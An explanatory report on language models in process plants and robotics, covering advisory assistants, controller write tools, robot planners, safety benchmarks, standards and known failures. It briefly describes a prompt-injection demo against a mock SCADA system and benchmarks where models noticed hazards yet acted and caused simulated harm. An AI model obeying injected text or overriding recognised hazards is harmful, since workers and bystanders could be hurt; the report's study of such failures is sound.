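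Starting a power station involves a long sequence of automatic steps, and each step waits for certain conditions, called permissives. A pump might start only if

ready = (oil pressure > 1.5 bar) AND (inlet valve open) AND (no active trip)

If the oil pressure is 1.3 bar, the sequence stops, and an operator who sees only "step 12 waiting" has to find the reason. The assistant identifies the condition blocking the step, recommends checks, finds similar stalls in earlier start-ups and answers follow-up questions.

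Ordinary software can evaluate the three terms and show which one is false, without a language model. The model is more useful for explaining why the oil pressure is low today. It might find the answer in a two-year-old note about a clogged filter. The danger is that it recommends a way around the condition when the oil pressure really is too low and running the pump would damage it. Emerson's product sheet describes only monitoring, explanations and recommendations, so the assistant's role is advisory. The sheet shows that power and water utilities can buy the assistant, but doesn't identify any that use it.

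ControlRooms, a company in Texas, sells a similar service to chemical and energy plants. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a company announcement from September 2026, lists four agents:

- Detect looks for unusual combinations among thousands of measurements. It uses what the company calls "Large Harmony Models", which learn the plant's normal behaviour from process data.
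- Advise suggests remedies, drawing on procedures, engineering documents and the findings of Detect.
- Log records operators' observations from text or voice notes.
- Handover drafts a summary for the next shift, in writing and as audio.

The announcement does not use the term "language model", but the last three jobs almost certainly need one. It does not describe the system sending commands to the plant's controls, so this system too only gives advice.

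ControlRooms reports that it is "live at over 30 plants". The figure is for the company as a whole and comes from the announcement that launched the four agents, so some plants may use only earlier software. If the number is roughly right, assistants of this kind have gone well beyond a few pilots.

Shift summaries can cause harm through what they leave out. Suppose a day operator mentions in a voice note that a high-level alarm is switched off for repairs. If the draft for the night shift omits this, the night operator may take the silent alarm to mean that the level is normal. ControlRooms promotes the agent as a replacement for patchy manual reports. A manual report can have the same gap, but the person writing it has to think through the shift, while a person who approves a fluent draft may not.

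### From a typed request to a valve

An assistant that reads live measurements needs a connection to the plant, and that connection can often carry commands too. Many plants use OPC UA, an industrial standard in which each value on a controller is a "node" with its own identifier. In *Beyond touch-based HMI*, Hofmann, Kreitlein and colleagues (2025) connected language models to a Siemens controller through OPC UA so that a user could type a request instead of searching touchscreen menus.

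The model gets a list of the available nodes and three tools. One reads a value, one writes a new value, and one adjusts a value by an amount or a percentage. Take a heated tank at 80 °C whose temperature setpoint is also 80 °C. An operator first asks for the current setpoint:

1. The operator types, "What is the temperature setpoint of tank 1?"
2. The model finds the node in its list and asks for `read(node = "ns=4;i=12")`.
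3. The AI application sends this as an MCP call to the adapter, the program that translates between MCP and the industrial protocol.
4. The adapter sends an OPC UA read request to the controller and receives the number 80.
5. The adapter passes the number back, and the model answers, "80 °C."

If the model reads the wrong node, the operator gets a wrong answer, but nothing in the tank changes. Suppose the operator then types, "Lower it by 5 degrees." The model should call `adjust(node = "ns=4;i=12", delta = -5)`. The tool reads 80, subtracts 5 and writes 75 to the controller, which starts to cool the tank on its next scan. No person sees the new value before it takes effect. The operator chose the change, but the model converted it into a command, and if it made a mistake, the controller would follow the command as it would a supervisor's.

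The adapter can stop this by blocking the write. In IndustriConnect, a set of adapters built by Xavier and colleagues, every call returns a record with four fields: whether the action succeeded, the data, any error, and details such as timing. If writes are disabled, the adapter refuses the command, leaves the setpoint at 80, and returns a failure with a reason. A model that receives only "failed" may try again or look for another way to make the change.

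Xavier and colleagues tested this in 870 runs with 2,820 tool calls. All 480 normal runs gave the expected result, including those where the correct result was a refused write. In another 210 runs they introduced faults, such as a node that does not exist, text sent to a numerical node, and the value 70,000 for a register that can hold at most 65,535. The adapters returned a clear error every time. The main weakness was reconnecting after a restart of the message server for MQTT, a protocol that passes messages through a central server. The adapter failed to reconnect within one second in all ten runs, but it recovered when it had three seconds.

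These tests did not use a language model. The researchers wrote the tool calls in advance and sent them to simulated devices. The results show that the adapters handle correct and incorrect calls as designed, but not how often a model would make the right call.

The safeguards are also coarse. The range check would accept 65,000 for a valve position that should be between 0 and 100%, because the register can store that number. The write switch applies to the whole adapter, so it cannot let a shift supervisor change a setpoint while blocking a trainee. Xavier and colleagues note that permissions for each user, an approval step and a secure log of the model's actions are missing. They also warn that hostile text in the model's input could trigger a write. For real plants, they recommend adding permissions for each tool, logging every write and requiring a person to approve writes that affect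 safety.

### Fifty commands to a real controller

Hofmann and colleagues tested what IndustriConnect left out. They gave five language models the same 50 typed commands and checked the controller's memory after each one. The controller was a real Siemens S7-1500 on a test bench, and it held four example values: motor speed, temperature and two text fields. A command could change one to four of these values, and the result counted as correct only if every change was right.

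GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano each got 48 of the 50 commands right, and GPT-5 mini got 49. Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B, got 45 each. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did as well as the larger GPT-5, which suggests that understanding the request was not the main difficulty.

Nine of the 15 failures involved a sign error, usually a missing minus. When asked to "reduce speed by 10", GPT-5 called the adjustment tool with 10 instead of −10, and the speed went up. In the heated tank, the same error would raise the setpoint from 80 to 85 °C instead of lowering it to 75 °C. None of IndustriConnect's checks would catch this, because 85 is a valid number for a valid node. A controller limit of 90 °C would also allow it. An operator who reads a confirmation showing the old and new values, "80 → 85", would probably catch the error.

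A tool that required the model to choose "increase" or "decrease" and supply a positive amount could prevent many of these errors, because the model would no longer need to include a minus sign. Hofmann and colleagues likewise conclude that tool design matters, since even the large models misused the tools.

Three failures involved running a tool twice. Qwen3-32B raised the motor speed by 40 instead of 20 because it repeated a call that had already succeeded. Absolute values are safer to repeat than relative changes, because writing 75 twice leaves the setpoint at 75, while lowering it from 80 by 5 twice leaves it at 70. This matters when the agent cannot tell whether its first command arrived, for instance after a lost connection. The researchers had a good reason to provide the adjustment tool, since it spares the model any arithmetic. Ordinary software could keep both advantages by calculating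 the new value once, showing it to the operator and then writing it as an absolute number.

In one test response, GPT-5 mini asked the user to confirm its interpretation, which was counted as a failure because the model did not act at once. In a control room, however, it is usually better to ask before carrying out an ambiguous command.

A 96% success rate is low for routine operation, though high for a demonstration. If each command independently had a 96% chance of being right, an operator who gave 20 commands per shift would have an error-free shift only 0.96²⁰ ≈ 44% of the time. These models date from August 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer sign errors. But the test had only four nodes, and a real plant has thousands with similar names.

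The set-up also put the list of machines and the credentials for connecting to them in the model's instructions. This is convenient on a test bench, but in a plant it would be safer to keep the credentials in the adapter, where a user can't persuade the model to reveal them.

### Choosing the setpoints of a process

Process optimisation software chooses new values itself instead of taking them from an operator's typed command. It might look for the temperature and feed rate that make the most product with the least steam. Plants have long used numerical methods for this, and Yokogawa's 2022 announcement lists three ways to add AI: it can propose target values to operators, enter the targets itself or move the valves directly. On the authority scale, these are an adviser, a supervisor and a direct controller. Yokogawa describes all three without a language model.

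The role of language models in Honeywell's products is less clear. In 2025 the company presented a "Plantwide Optimizer" agent that gives operators a ranked list of adjustments and the value of each. A newer product, Plant Cognition, recommends operating targets and draws on the process knowledge of UOP, Honeywell's refining technology business. Honeywell lists model predictive control, reinforcement learning and small language models among the techniques its agents use, but Control Global's reports do not specify which one calculates the targets. A numerical method probably calculates them, and a language model may explain the result.

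In a distillation column, adding heat at the bottom changes the purity, the liquid level and the steam bill together, and the full effect may take hours to appear. A numerical optimiser can balance these effects, while a language model could supply facts that exist only as text, such as a maintenance note that a pump must stay below 80% of its capacity until Friday. Once an engineer has confirmed the 80% limit, the optimiser could apply it.

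Some physical experiments in which a language model chooses the control settings itself are very small. Vyas and Mercangöz, for example, connected GPT-3.5 to two laboratory heaters. A refinery column has many more variables, and a mistake there can spoil hours of production. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a current model could run such a column.

Honeywell's 2025 demonstration included a more modest use, in which the operator supplies the strategy and the assistant turns it into an action. A user can tell the assistant to reduce a feed rate if a certain temperature is reached, and the assistant asks for confirmation. Even this simple request leaves a lot open. If the software translated "cut the feed by 10% above 150 °C" into a controller rule, an obvious version would be

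`IF Temp > 150 THEN Feed := 0.9 * Feed; END_IF;`

The controller would run this line on every scan while the temperature stayed high, so the feed setpoint would fall to 90% of its original value, then 81%, then 73%. After ten scans, which can take less than a second, it would be at 35%. The operator would have approved this faulty rule by confirming "cut the feed by 10%", which correctly describes the intended change.

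## How are language models used to plan the work of robots?

In process plants, language models mostly advise people. In robotics they often choose the next action themselves, because a fixed program is of little use when the objects in front of the robot keep changing. The damage that a bad choice can do depends on the layers beneath it. A typical robot has four:

- The task planner divides a job into steps, such as "pick up the mug" and "put it in the dishwasher".
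- The motion planner finds a path for the arm that avoids every obstacle the robot knows about.
- Servo controllers move the joints along that path, in control loops that often run hundreds of times a second or more.
- Safety-rated hardware limits speed and force, or stops the robot when a person comes too close, whatever the other layers command.

Language models are mainly used in the top layer of a robot's control system. Vision-language-action models, which developers make by retraining models that read text and images, also replace the motion planner. Neither kind of model is nearly fast enough to run the servo loops.

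### Choosing from a list of skills

SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022, was an early and influential language-model planner. Its robot had a library of ready-made skills, each with a short description in words. Before every step, the system gave each skill *s* a score:

score(*s*) = p(*s*) × v(*s*)

Here p(*s*) is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step, and v(*s*) is a learned estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed in the robot's current situation. Suppose someone asks for help with a spilled drink and no sponge is in view. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "find a sponge" 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the robot looks for a sponge. It then adds that step to the text and scores all the skills again. Including v(*s*) filters out many impossible steps, but neither factor measures harm. If a robot is good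 at switching on a stove, that skill gets a high v(*s*) even when a tissue box is on the burner.

Newer planners call their skills as software tools. Boston Dynamics tried this with Spot, its four-legged robot, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model that interprets images and text. The experiment, which grew out of a 2025 hackathon, had Spot tidy a living room:

1. Engineers wrote a short script for each permitted action: moving between locations, taking pictures, identifying objects, grasping them and putting them down.
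2. They described each script to the model in words. "Take a picture" was too vague, so they added, for example, that Spot's front cameras are too low to show what is on a raised surface.
3. The model received a written job, such as putting the shoes at the front door on the shoe rack.
4. It requested a picture, located a shoe and called the pick-up script.
5. Spot's existing software worked out the walking and the arm movements.
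6. The script returned the result in words, for instance "I can't pick up something while my hand is full", and the model chose its next action.

The model could only use the scripts in this set, which kept the robot fairly predictable, but it could still use a permitted script on the wrong object. It was a supervisor on the scale of authority levels. Boston Dynamics calls the work experimental.

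Google DeepMind released a newer planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on 30 July 2026. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), developers can give it navigation software or a vision-language-action model as a tool, and it watches live video to decide when to start the next step. That decision is still difficult, and the model was right 57.4% of the time when it had to sort video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. It did better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy there was 91.3% and its average error was 0.96 seconds, which is harmless when a robot is stacking shoes but can easily overfill a cup.

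### Writing the robot's program

A model can also write a whole program, which the robot then runs. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's first report on this family of models, includes robot control through generated code, without any extra training on robot movements. For a table, the model might write:

`for item in find_objects("table"): pick(item); place(item, "dishwasher")`

One call to the model is now enough for any number of objects, and an engineer or a checking program can inspect the code before the robot runs it. But the model wrote the code without knowing what would happen during the job. If a mug slips, this program continues with an empty gripper, and if someone has left a phone on the table, it puts the phone in the dishwasher.

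Factory robots run programs written in their vendors' own languages, such as ABB's RAPID. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model, correctly changed the arguments of movement commands in RAPID programs in more than 99% of cases and added an offset in about 92%. Its accuracy at reversing a routine was 77% with German instructions and 84% with English ones.

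Reversing a routine is harder than it looks. Take an arm that moves from its start position to a point above a part, then descends slowly:

`MoveL Above, v500, fine, Gripper; MoveL Part, v50, fine, Gripper;`

Each command gives a destination and a speed in millimetres per second. On the way back, the arm should rise to `Above` at 50, then return to its start position at 500. If the model swaps these two commands, the arm leaves the part at 500, ten times the intended speed.

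Fares also describes a system by Antero and colleagues in which one model assembles a plan from human-written blocks and a second model checks it. The system produced valid plans for 8 of 11 tasks. Current models would very likely do better.

The programming products on sale are more modest and serve as engineering tools. ABB has added an assistant to RobotStudio, its robot programming software, that answers questions from the company's manuals. The assistant also gives step-by-step help with RAPID code, according to ABB's *Robot programming made faster, easier, and more accessible*. KUKA's engineers use a language model for the PLC code around their robots. In November 2026, Siemens (2026) announced an engineering agent that selects a gripper for a described object, adapts its design, tests it in simulation and prepares it for 3D printing.

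### Models that output movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into a movement. The robot makes the movement, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats, so the VLA controls the robot directly. Some VLAs generate a batch of continuous values at a time. Others generate each movement as tokens, as a language model does with words. For example, if the tokens 0 to 255 represent movements from −10 to +10 millimetres, token 204 means −10 + 20 × 204/255 = 6 millimetres.

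VLAs inherit much from language models. OpenVLA builds on Llama 2, and π0 builds on a Google model that reads images and text. But retraining these models to control robots changes what they can do. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Before You Jump In* that VLAs learn by copying demonstrations, and that this training does not cover when to refuse an instruction that is physically possible. A VLA that outputs only movements also produces no list of steps that people could check.

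*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a planner that directs a vision-language-action model (VLA), and Gemini Robotics 2 extends this design. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the new VLA controls an entire humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2, including a hand that has 22 independent movements and can tie knots. The planner can manage tasks that take several minutes and hundreds of decisions. A smaller VLA runs on the robot itself without a network connection, and typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. Parada acknowledges that the robots still have to get faster. Developers can use the planner now, but at the July launch the VLAs were available only to early-access partners.

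GPT-6 Astra's direct control of robot arms already blurs the boundary between planners and VLAs.

### What robots have done in factories

One of the best-documented trials of humanoid robots was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two Figure 02 robots took part for 11 months, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). They placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts.

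Figure aimed to load all three parts correctly in over 99% of cycles, with no human interventions in a shift. It published these targets but not the results. The total of 90,000 parts, at three per cycle, is 30,000 cycles, so even a 99% success rate would mean about 300 cycles with a misplaced part. At the required 84 seconds each, the 30,000 cycles would take 700 hours, well short of the 1,250-hour total. The remaining time could be waiting, testing or recovery from errors, and the number of interventions would help to show which.

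Figure's account does not mention a language model, so the pilot shows that humanoids can do useful work on a production line, but not that a language model can plan it. The next project does not show this either. In June 2026 BMW Group (2026) announced that Figure 03, the successor robot, would sort mixed parts into trolleys in the order that assembly workers need them. BMW did not say how many robots it would use.

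Plant inspection is a clearer commercial use of a language model. Boston Dynamics has built Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 into the software that analyses Spot's inspection images. Spot photographs thermometers, pressure gauges and sight glasses around a site, and the model can read the instruments (Google DeepMind, 2026), so its role is advisory.

### Do planners avoid dangerous steps?

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) separated the ability to plan from the ability to avoid danger. Their benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks in a formal planning language. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can either leave the knife on the table or shut it in a drawer. A rule adds 1 to a danger counter if the robot leaves the knife on a table near a child, and the plan is safe only if the counter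 is 0 at the end. The model is told about the child but not about the rule. Ordinary software, rather than another language model, checks the plan against the rule.

On the 1,044 hardest tasks, Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 did best at its highest reasoning setting, but almost one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous.

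Zhang and colleagues found that the share of tasks a model completes safely, S, is close to a product:

S ≈ F × SI

F is the share of tasks with a workable plan, and SI is the share in which the model avoids the danger, whether or not the plan works. Multiplying them gives S, the share of tasks completed safely. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters has an F of 0.5% and an SI of 41.4%, so its S is 0.2%. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion has an F of 52.5% and an SI of 52.0%, so its S is 27%. The larger model completes over a hundred times as many tasks safely, almost entirely because it plans better, so S alone makes it look far more careful than it is. Three proprietary reasoning models were exceptions, with higher SI scores of between 71% and 81%.

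Language models also have difficulty planning long jobs safely. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) first asked models whether single actions were safe, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also rejected almost a quarter of the safe ones. The models then had to plan household jobs averaging about 22 steps, in scenes with around 12 hazards. For example, to heat a slice of potato, a robot might first have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78% of these jobs safely, and no other model reached 65%. The models received a perfect written description of each scene, so errors in perception did not cause these failures.

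These two studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Chang and colleagues tested current models by having them control a simulated arm from camera images. Their benchmark, LBJ-Bench, has 91 hazardous household scenes in which the only safe response is to decline. In one scene, the model is told to close a microwave, but a cat is sitting in the path of the door. Software checks the state of the simulator to determine whether the harm occurred. The researchers also showed each model the same scenes and asked only whether the instruction was risky.

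| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked (%) | Refused when in control (%) | Failed without harm (%) | Caused harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 4.0 | 23.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 4.0 | 39.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7 | 24.9 | 28.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7 | 3.3 | 93.8 | 2.9 |

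Qwen had a low harm rate because it failed at nearly every task. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) show the same effect. The released version of π0.5 caused harm in 19% of episodes, which rose to 35% after the researchers trained it on harmless versions of the tasks.

In about half of the harmful episodes, the controlling model's notes contained no reference to the victim or the hazard. In another 16%, the model identified a danger but went ahead, usually with some precaution. For example, GPT-6 Astra planned to keep clear of a cat but still hit it with a door. Harm was most frequent in the poisoning category, at 61% of episodes, where an action such as putting a closed bottle of medicine within a baby's reach is physically easy and looks innocent.

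The test probably made the models look somewhat worse than they would in a carefully designed product. The instructions did not mention safety, and the researchers set reasoning to low where they could. Adding a one-sentence reminder that the people and animals were living beings cut the average harm rate from 37% to 30%. The software does not simulate heat or breakage, so "harm" means that the robot created a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner.

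*ARC* (2026) summarises ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark whose tests include limits on the robot's force and reach. Every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke these limits in at least 30% of cases when it had to combine them with physics and images. Google DeepMind has since introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

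### "Clear the table"

Suppose a robot arm that can lift 3 kilograms gets the instruction "clear the table". On the table are a mug, a 6-kilogram pot and a bottle of drain cleaner, and a toddler is playing nearby. The planner produces this list:

1. `pick(mug); place(mug, dishwasher)`
2. `pick(pot); place(pot, counter)`
3. `pick(cleaner); place(cleaner, low_shelf)`

The plan's first step is fine, but the pot is too heavy for the robot and the toddler can reach the low shelf. Many designs add a software check between the planner and the robot. Safety Chip, one of the designs surveyed in *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), compares proposed actions with written rules, blocks any that break them and prompts the model to try again.

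| Layer | The pot | The drain cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | Can skip it if it knows the arm's limit and guesses the weight correctly | Can choose a high cupboard if it connects the bottle, the shelf and the child |
| Software check | Can block the step if a database lists the weight | Can block the step if somebody wrote a rule about chemicals; misses it if the planner calls the bottle "white container" |
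| Motion planner | Finds a clear path; can object only if it receives the weight | Finds a clear path and has no reason to object |
| Servo controllers | Can detect an overload as the arm starts to lift, and stop | Detect nothing unusual |
| Safety-rated hardware | Can stop the arm if it exceeds a force limit | Can stop the arm if the child comes too close, but cannot object to where the bottle ends up |

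The pot meets physical resistance, so even the lower layers may detect the mistake. With the drain cleaner there is no such resistance, every movement is slow, gentle and within limits, and the danger begins after the robot has finished. Only the planner and the software check have the information needed to prevent it.

### What ISO 10218 requires of the cell

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the robot cell, which is the robot together with its gripper, workpieces, guards and surrounding equipment. The new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed both parts under its Machinery Directive,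 so a manufacturer that follows them can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements they cover.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default levels of dependability for several functions. They use performance levels (PL), a scale from a to e, or the SIL scale of IEC 61508:

- An emergency stop needs PL c or SIL 1.
- A protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain might trigger, needs PL d or SIL 2.
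- A reduced-speed function must hold the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less, also at PL d or SIL 2.

A designer may depart from these levels only after a more thorough risk assessment. The functions have to work whether the robot's next step comes from an engineer, a conventional program or a language model.

Where people and robots share a space, one option is to keep them a minimum distance apart. A simplified version of the calculation is

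*D* = *v*ₕ(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*ᵣ*t*₁ + *b* + *c*

where *v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*₁ is the time to detect the person and react, *t*₂ is the time to stop, *b* is the robot's braking distance and *c* is an allowance for error. With a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 1, times of 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, 0.15 metres of braking and a 0.1-metre allowance, *D* is 0.99 metres. A detector that took one second longer would add 2.6 metres.

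Detection by a language model is therefore a poor substitute for a safety-rated scanner, even leaving aside how often it misses a person. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid when somebody is near and lets it resume once the area is clear. This is a worthwhile extra layer of protection, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates that model, describes the company's human detection as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

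The revised Part 2 also counts the task program as part of the robot application, which the integrator (the company that builds the cell) has to make safe. ISO (2025) notes that risk depends on what the robot handles, and contrasts a hot metal bolt with a box of paper tissues. An integrator can examine one fixed program for one kind of part. If a language model composes a new sequence for each request, the integrator has to consider every combination of skill, object and destination that the cell permits, or limit what the cell permits until there are few enough combinations to examine.

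ISO's Part 2 does not cover consumer products or service robots in places open to the public, so it would not apply to the table-clearing robot in a family kitchen. It also excludes hazards from mobility when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform. A humanoid that walks between racks in a car plant may need further standards to cover its walking, and the maker of a household robot might turn to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products.

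## What has gone wrong so far?

Web searches up to 5 December 2026 found no confirmed case in which a language model's code, advice or command injured somebody or caused an accident in a working plant or building. They did find a controller destroyed on a test bench, some smaller failures on laboratory equipment and a few errors that people caught in time. The searches covered two large AI incident databases, the trade press, research papers and published work on US injury records. They did not use the databases' own search tools, and they did not cover engineers' forums or the full accident files of regulators such as the US Chemical Safety Board, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

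### Accidents that only look like matches

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news articles about the same event, listed about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that these entries include broad stories as well as single events, so the total is not a count of accidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "incident" as involving actual harm and a "hazard" as involving potential harm. The AI Incident Database, the other large collection, also accepts alleged harm and near harm.

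Several entries involve machinery or an industrial accident, but in none of them is there evidence that a language model gave the command:

- A robot at Tesla's Texas factory seriously injured an engineer in 2021. Somebody had left it active during maintenance, according to the OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023).
- A robot fell on a worker at a car-parts factory in India. The AI Incident Database's *Manufacturing Robot Failure Caused Factory Worker's Death in India* blames a sensor fault.
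- A humanoid robot hit and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) attributes this to a malfunction and does not mention a language model.
- Batteries, generators and cooling units in data centres wore out early or failed. The cause in the OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) is the uneven power demand of AI computing, which would strain the equipment whatever the software was calculating.
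- An expert witness reportedly used ChatGPT to write much of a report for a lawsuit about an explosion, according to the AI Incident Database. The model wrote about an accident after it had happened.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot-related accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, these figures are a baseline for conventional robots, which don't use language models. A later increase would not by itself show that language models were responsible, because factories also keep installing more robots.

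### Errors that people caught

There are few published examples of errors caught before they caused harm, probably because engineers correct faulty code every day and have no reason to announce it. In one example, ABB's experts spotted a miswired valve signal during a 2025 trial of Spec2Control, an engineering tool.

In an older example, Control Design's *How do ChatGPT results compare to real-life experiences?* reports that an early ChatGPT failed badly when people asked it for a start-stop circuit with anti-tie-down protection. A press may require the operator to hold two buttons, one with each hand, to keep both hands away from the moving parts. An operator who tapes one button down can work with a hand in the press. Anti-tie-down logic prevents this by requiring both buttons to be released before each new cycle. The column is weak evidence about current models, and it describes other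 people's attempts, not a particular machine. But the example is a good one because a program without this protection would run the press normally until someone taped a button down.

### The controller that Forescout destroyed

The clearest case of physical damage comes from a security test, which Kovacs reported in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (2026) on 1 September. To test how far AI could help an attacker, researchers at the cyber-security company Forescout gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, access to a real PLC made by WAGO and guided its work closely. Towards the end, the agent wrote increasingly complex programs and ran them on the controller. One program wrote to memory that corresponded to flash, the permanent storage where a controller normally keeps its own software, and ruined the PLC for good.

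The agent could run its programs on the PLC without an engineer installing them, so it was in effect a direct controller. The researchers had no debugger, a tool that shows what is in memory while a program runs. They think a debugger would have made the failed programs easier to diagnose, and that a stronger separation between the PLC's software and hardware could have limited the damage.

A bad write to flash memory is harder to undo than most of the errors described so far. An operator can correct a wrong setpoint by entering the right one, but a bad flash write may erase the software needed to make the correction. An adapter that exposes only named values, like those that Xavier and colleagues built, would normally prevent an agent from accessing that memory.

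Forescout concludes that an authorised agent taking a wrong action on physical equipment is a more immediate risk than an agent deciding to attack. That is plausible, but the test supports it only indirectly, because the researchers deliberately ran code that the manufacturer never meant the controller to run. An engineer's assistant would not normally do that.

The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* labels the event a hazard on the grounds that nobody had reported actual harm, yet it also lists economic or property harm and describes the destruction of the hardware. The contradiction may arise because AI generates these explanations. Anyone who filters the OECD's monitor for incidents will miss this case.

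### Other failures on real equipment

Forescout's controller is the only item in this table that suffered reported damage.

| Date | Equipment | Authority level | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Atomic force microscope | Supervisor | Models strayed from their instructions | Failed tasks |
| 2025 | Two small laboratory heaters | Direct controller | Slow decisions by GPT-3.5 | Extra rounds of correction |
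| 2025 | Siemens PLC on a test bench | Supervisor, in effect | Missing minus signs and repeated commands | A stored motor speed rose instead of falling, or rose too far |
| September 2026 | WAGO PLC on a test bench | Direct controller | A program wrote to flash memory | Controller permanently destroyed |

*Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) tested models from 2024 on operating an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip that can break if it presses too hard. Small changes in the wording of a prompt could greatly change how well GPT-4o performed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did poorly even though it was excellent at answering questions about materials. Current models are much stronger, but it is still worth testing whether a model that knows a subject can also operate an instrument.

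The microscope is an example of a "self-driving laboratory", in which software chooses experiments and automatic equipment carries them out. According to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), the most common failures in these laboratories involve actions the equipment cannot properly carry out, such as dispensing a liquid that clogs or choosing a setting outside an instrument's operating range. These failures usually waste an experiment. They are not specific to language models, since many of these laboratories use numerical optimisers.

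### Failures in simulation

Far more failures have occurred in simulation, including those of the PLCWorld programs and the robot planners that harmed simulated pets and children. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) reports tests in which a small Qwen model made 28 unsafe attempts under the weaker of two sets of checks, and 16 went through. The stricter set blocked all 64 unsafe attempts made under it, but the test's rules defined which attempts were unsafe, so this result covers only dangers that somebody had anticipated. *OperAItor* (2026) warns that an agent in a chemical plant may identify a fault correctly and still recommend a step that brings on a protective shutdown sooner.

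*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, by veganmosfet, shows that text from an outside source can also redirect a model connected to a mock SCADA system. The factory damaged in the scenario is fictional. A US government warning, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), concerns a different problem, criminals' use of language models against utilities.

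### Why accidents could be missing from the record

AI incident databases contain only incidents that someone reported publicly or submitted voluntarily, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, reports that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A spoiled batch at a small machine builder in Germany or Japan would probably never appear in them.

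Plants seldom publish near misses. The SANS Institute, a cyber-security training organisation, surveyed 696 people who work with industrial control systems. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 34% of them (roughly 240) had experienced a cyber incident in the past year, and that 72% of the incidents caused downtime. The press very probably covered only a small part of these incidents. Plants noticed only 41% of them within 24 hours. The survey did not cover faults in model-written code, which might take longer to find because there is no intruder to detect.

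Even when a plant finds a faulty line of code, its records may not show whether an engineer or an AI tool wrote it. MBT Magazine's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* explains that an AI tool on an engineer's laptop can work with that engineer's permissions. The plant's log may then show only the engineer's name. The same is true if the engineer copies code from a chat window. Agents also tend to fail without any obvious sign. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes agents that appear to be working normally while producing plausible but wrong output. It adds that many legal cases end in private settlements, which leave no public account of the cause.

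Official records also have gaps. US injury data have no standard codes for robot-related injuries and lack details of how they happened, according to the CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. The online database RISI collected incidents in industrial control systems, including the 1997 shutdown of a British food plant after somebody loaded the wrong code into a PLC. It was last updated in January 2015, almost eight years before ChatGPT's release.

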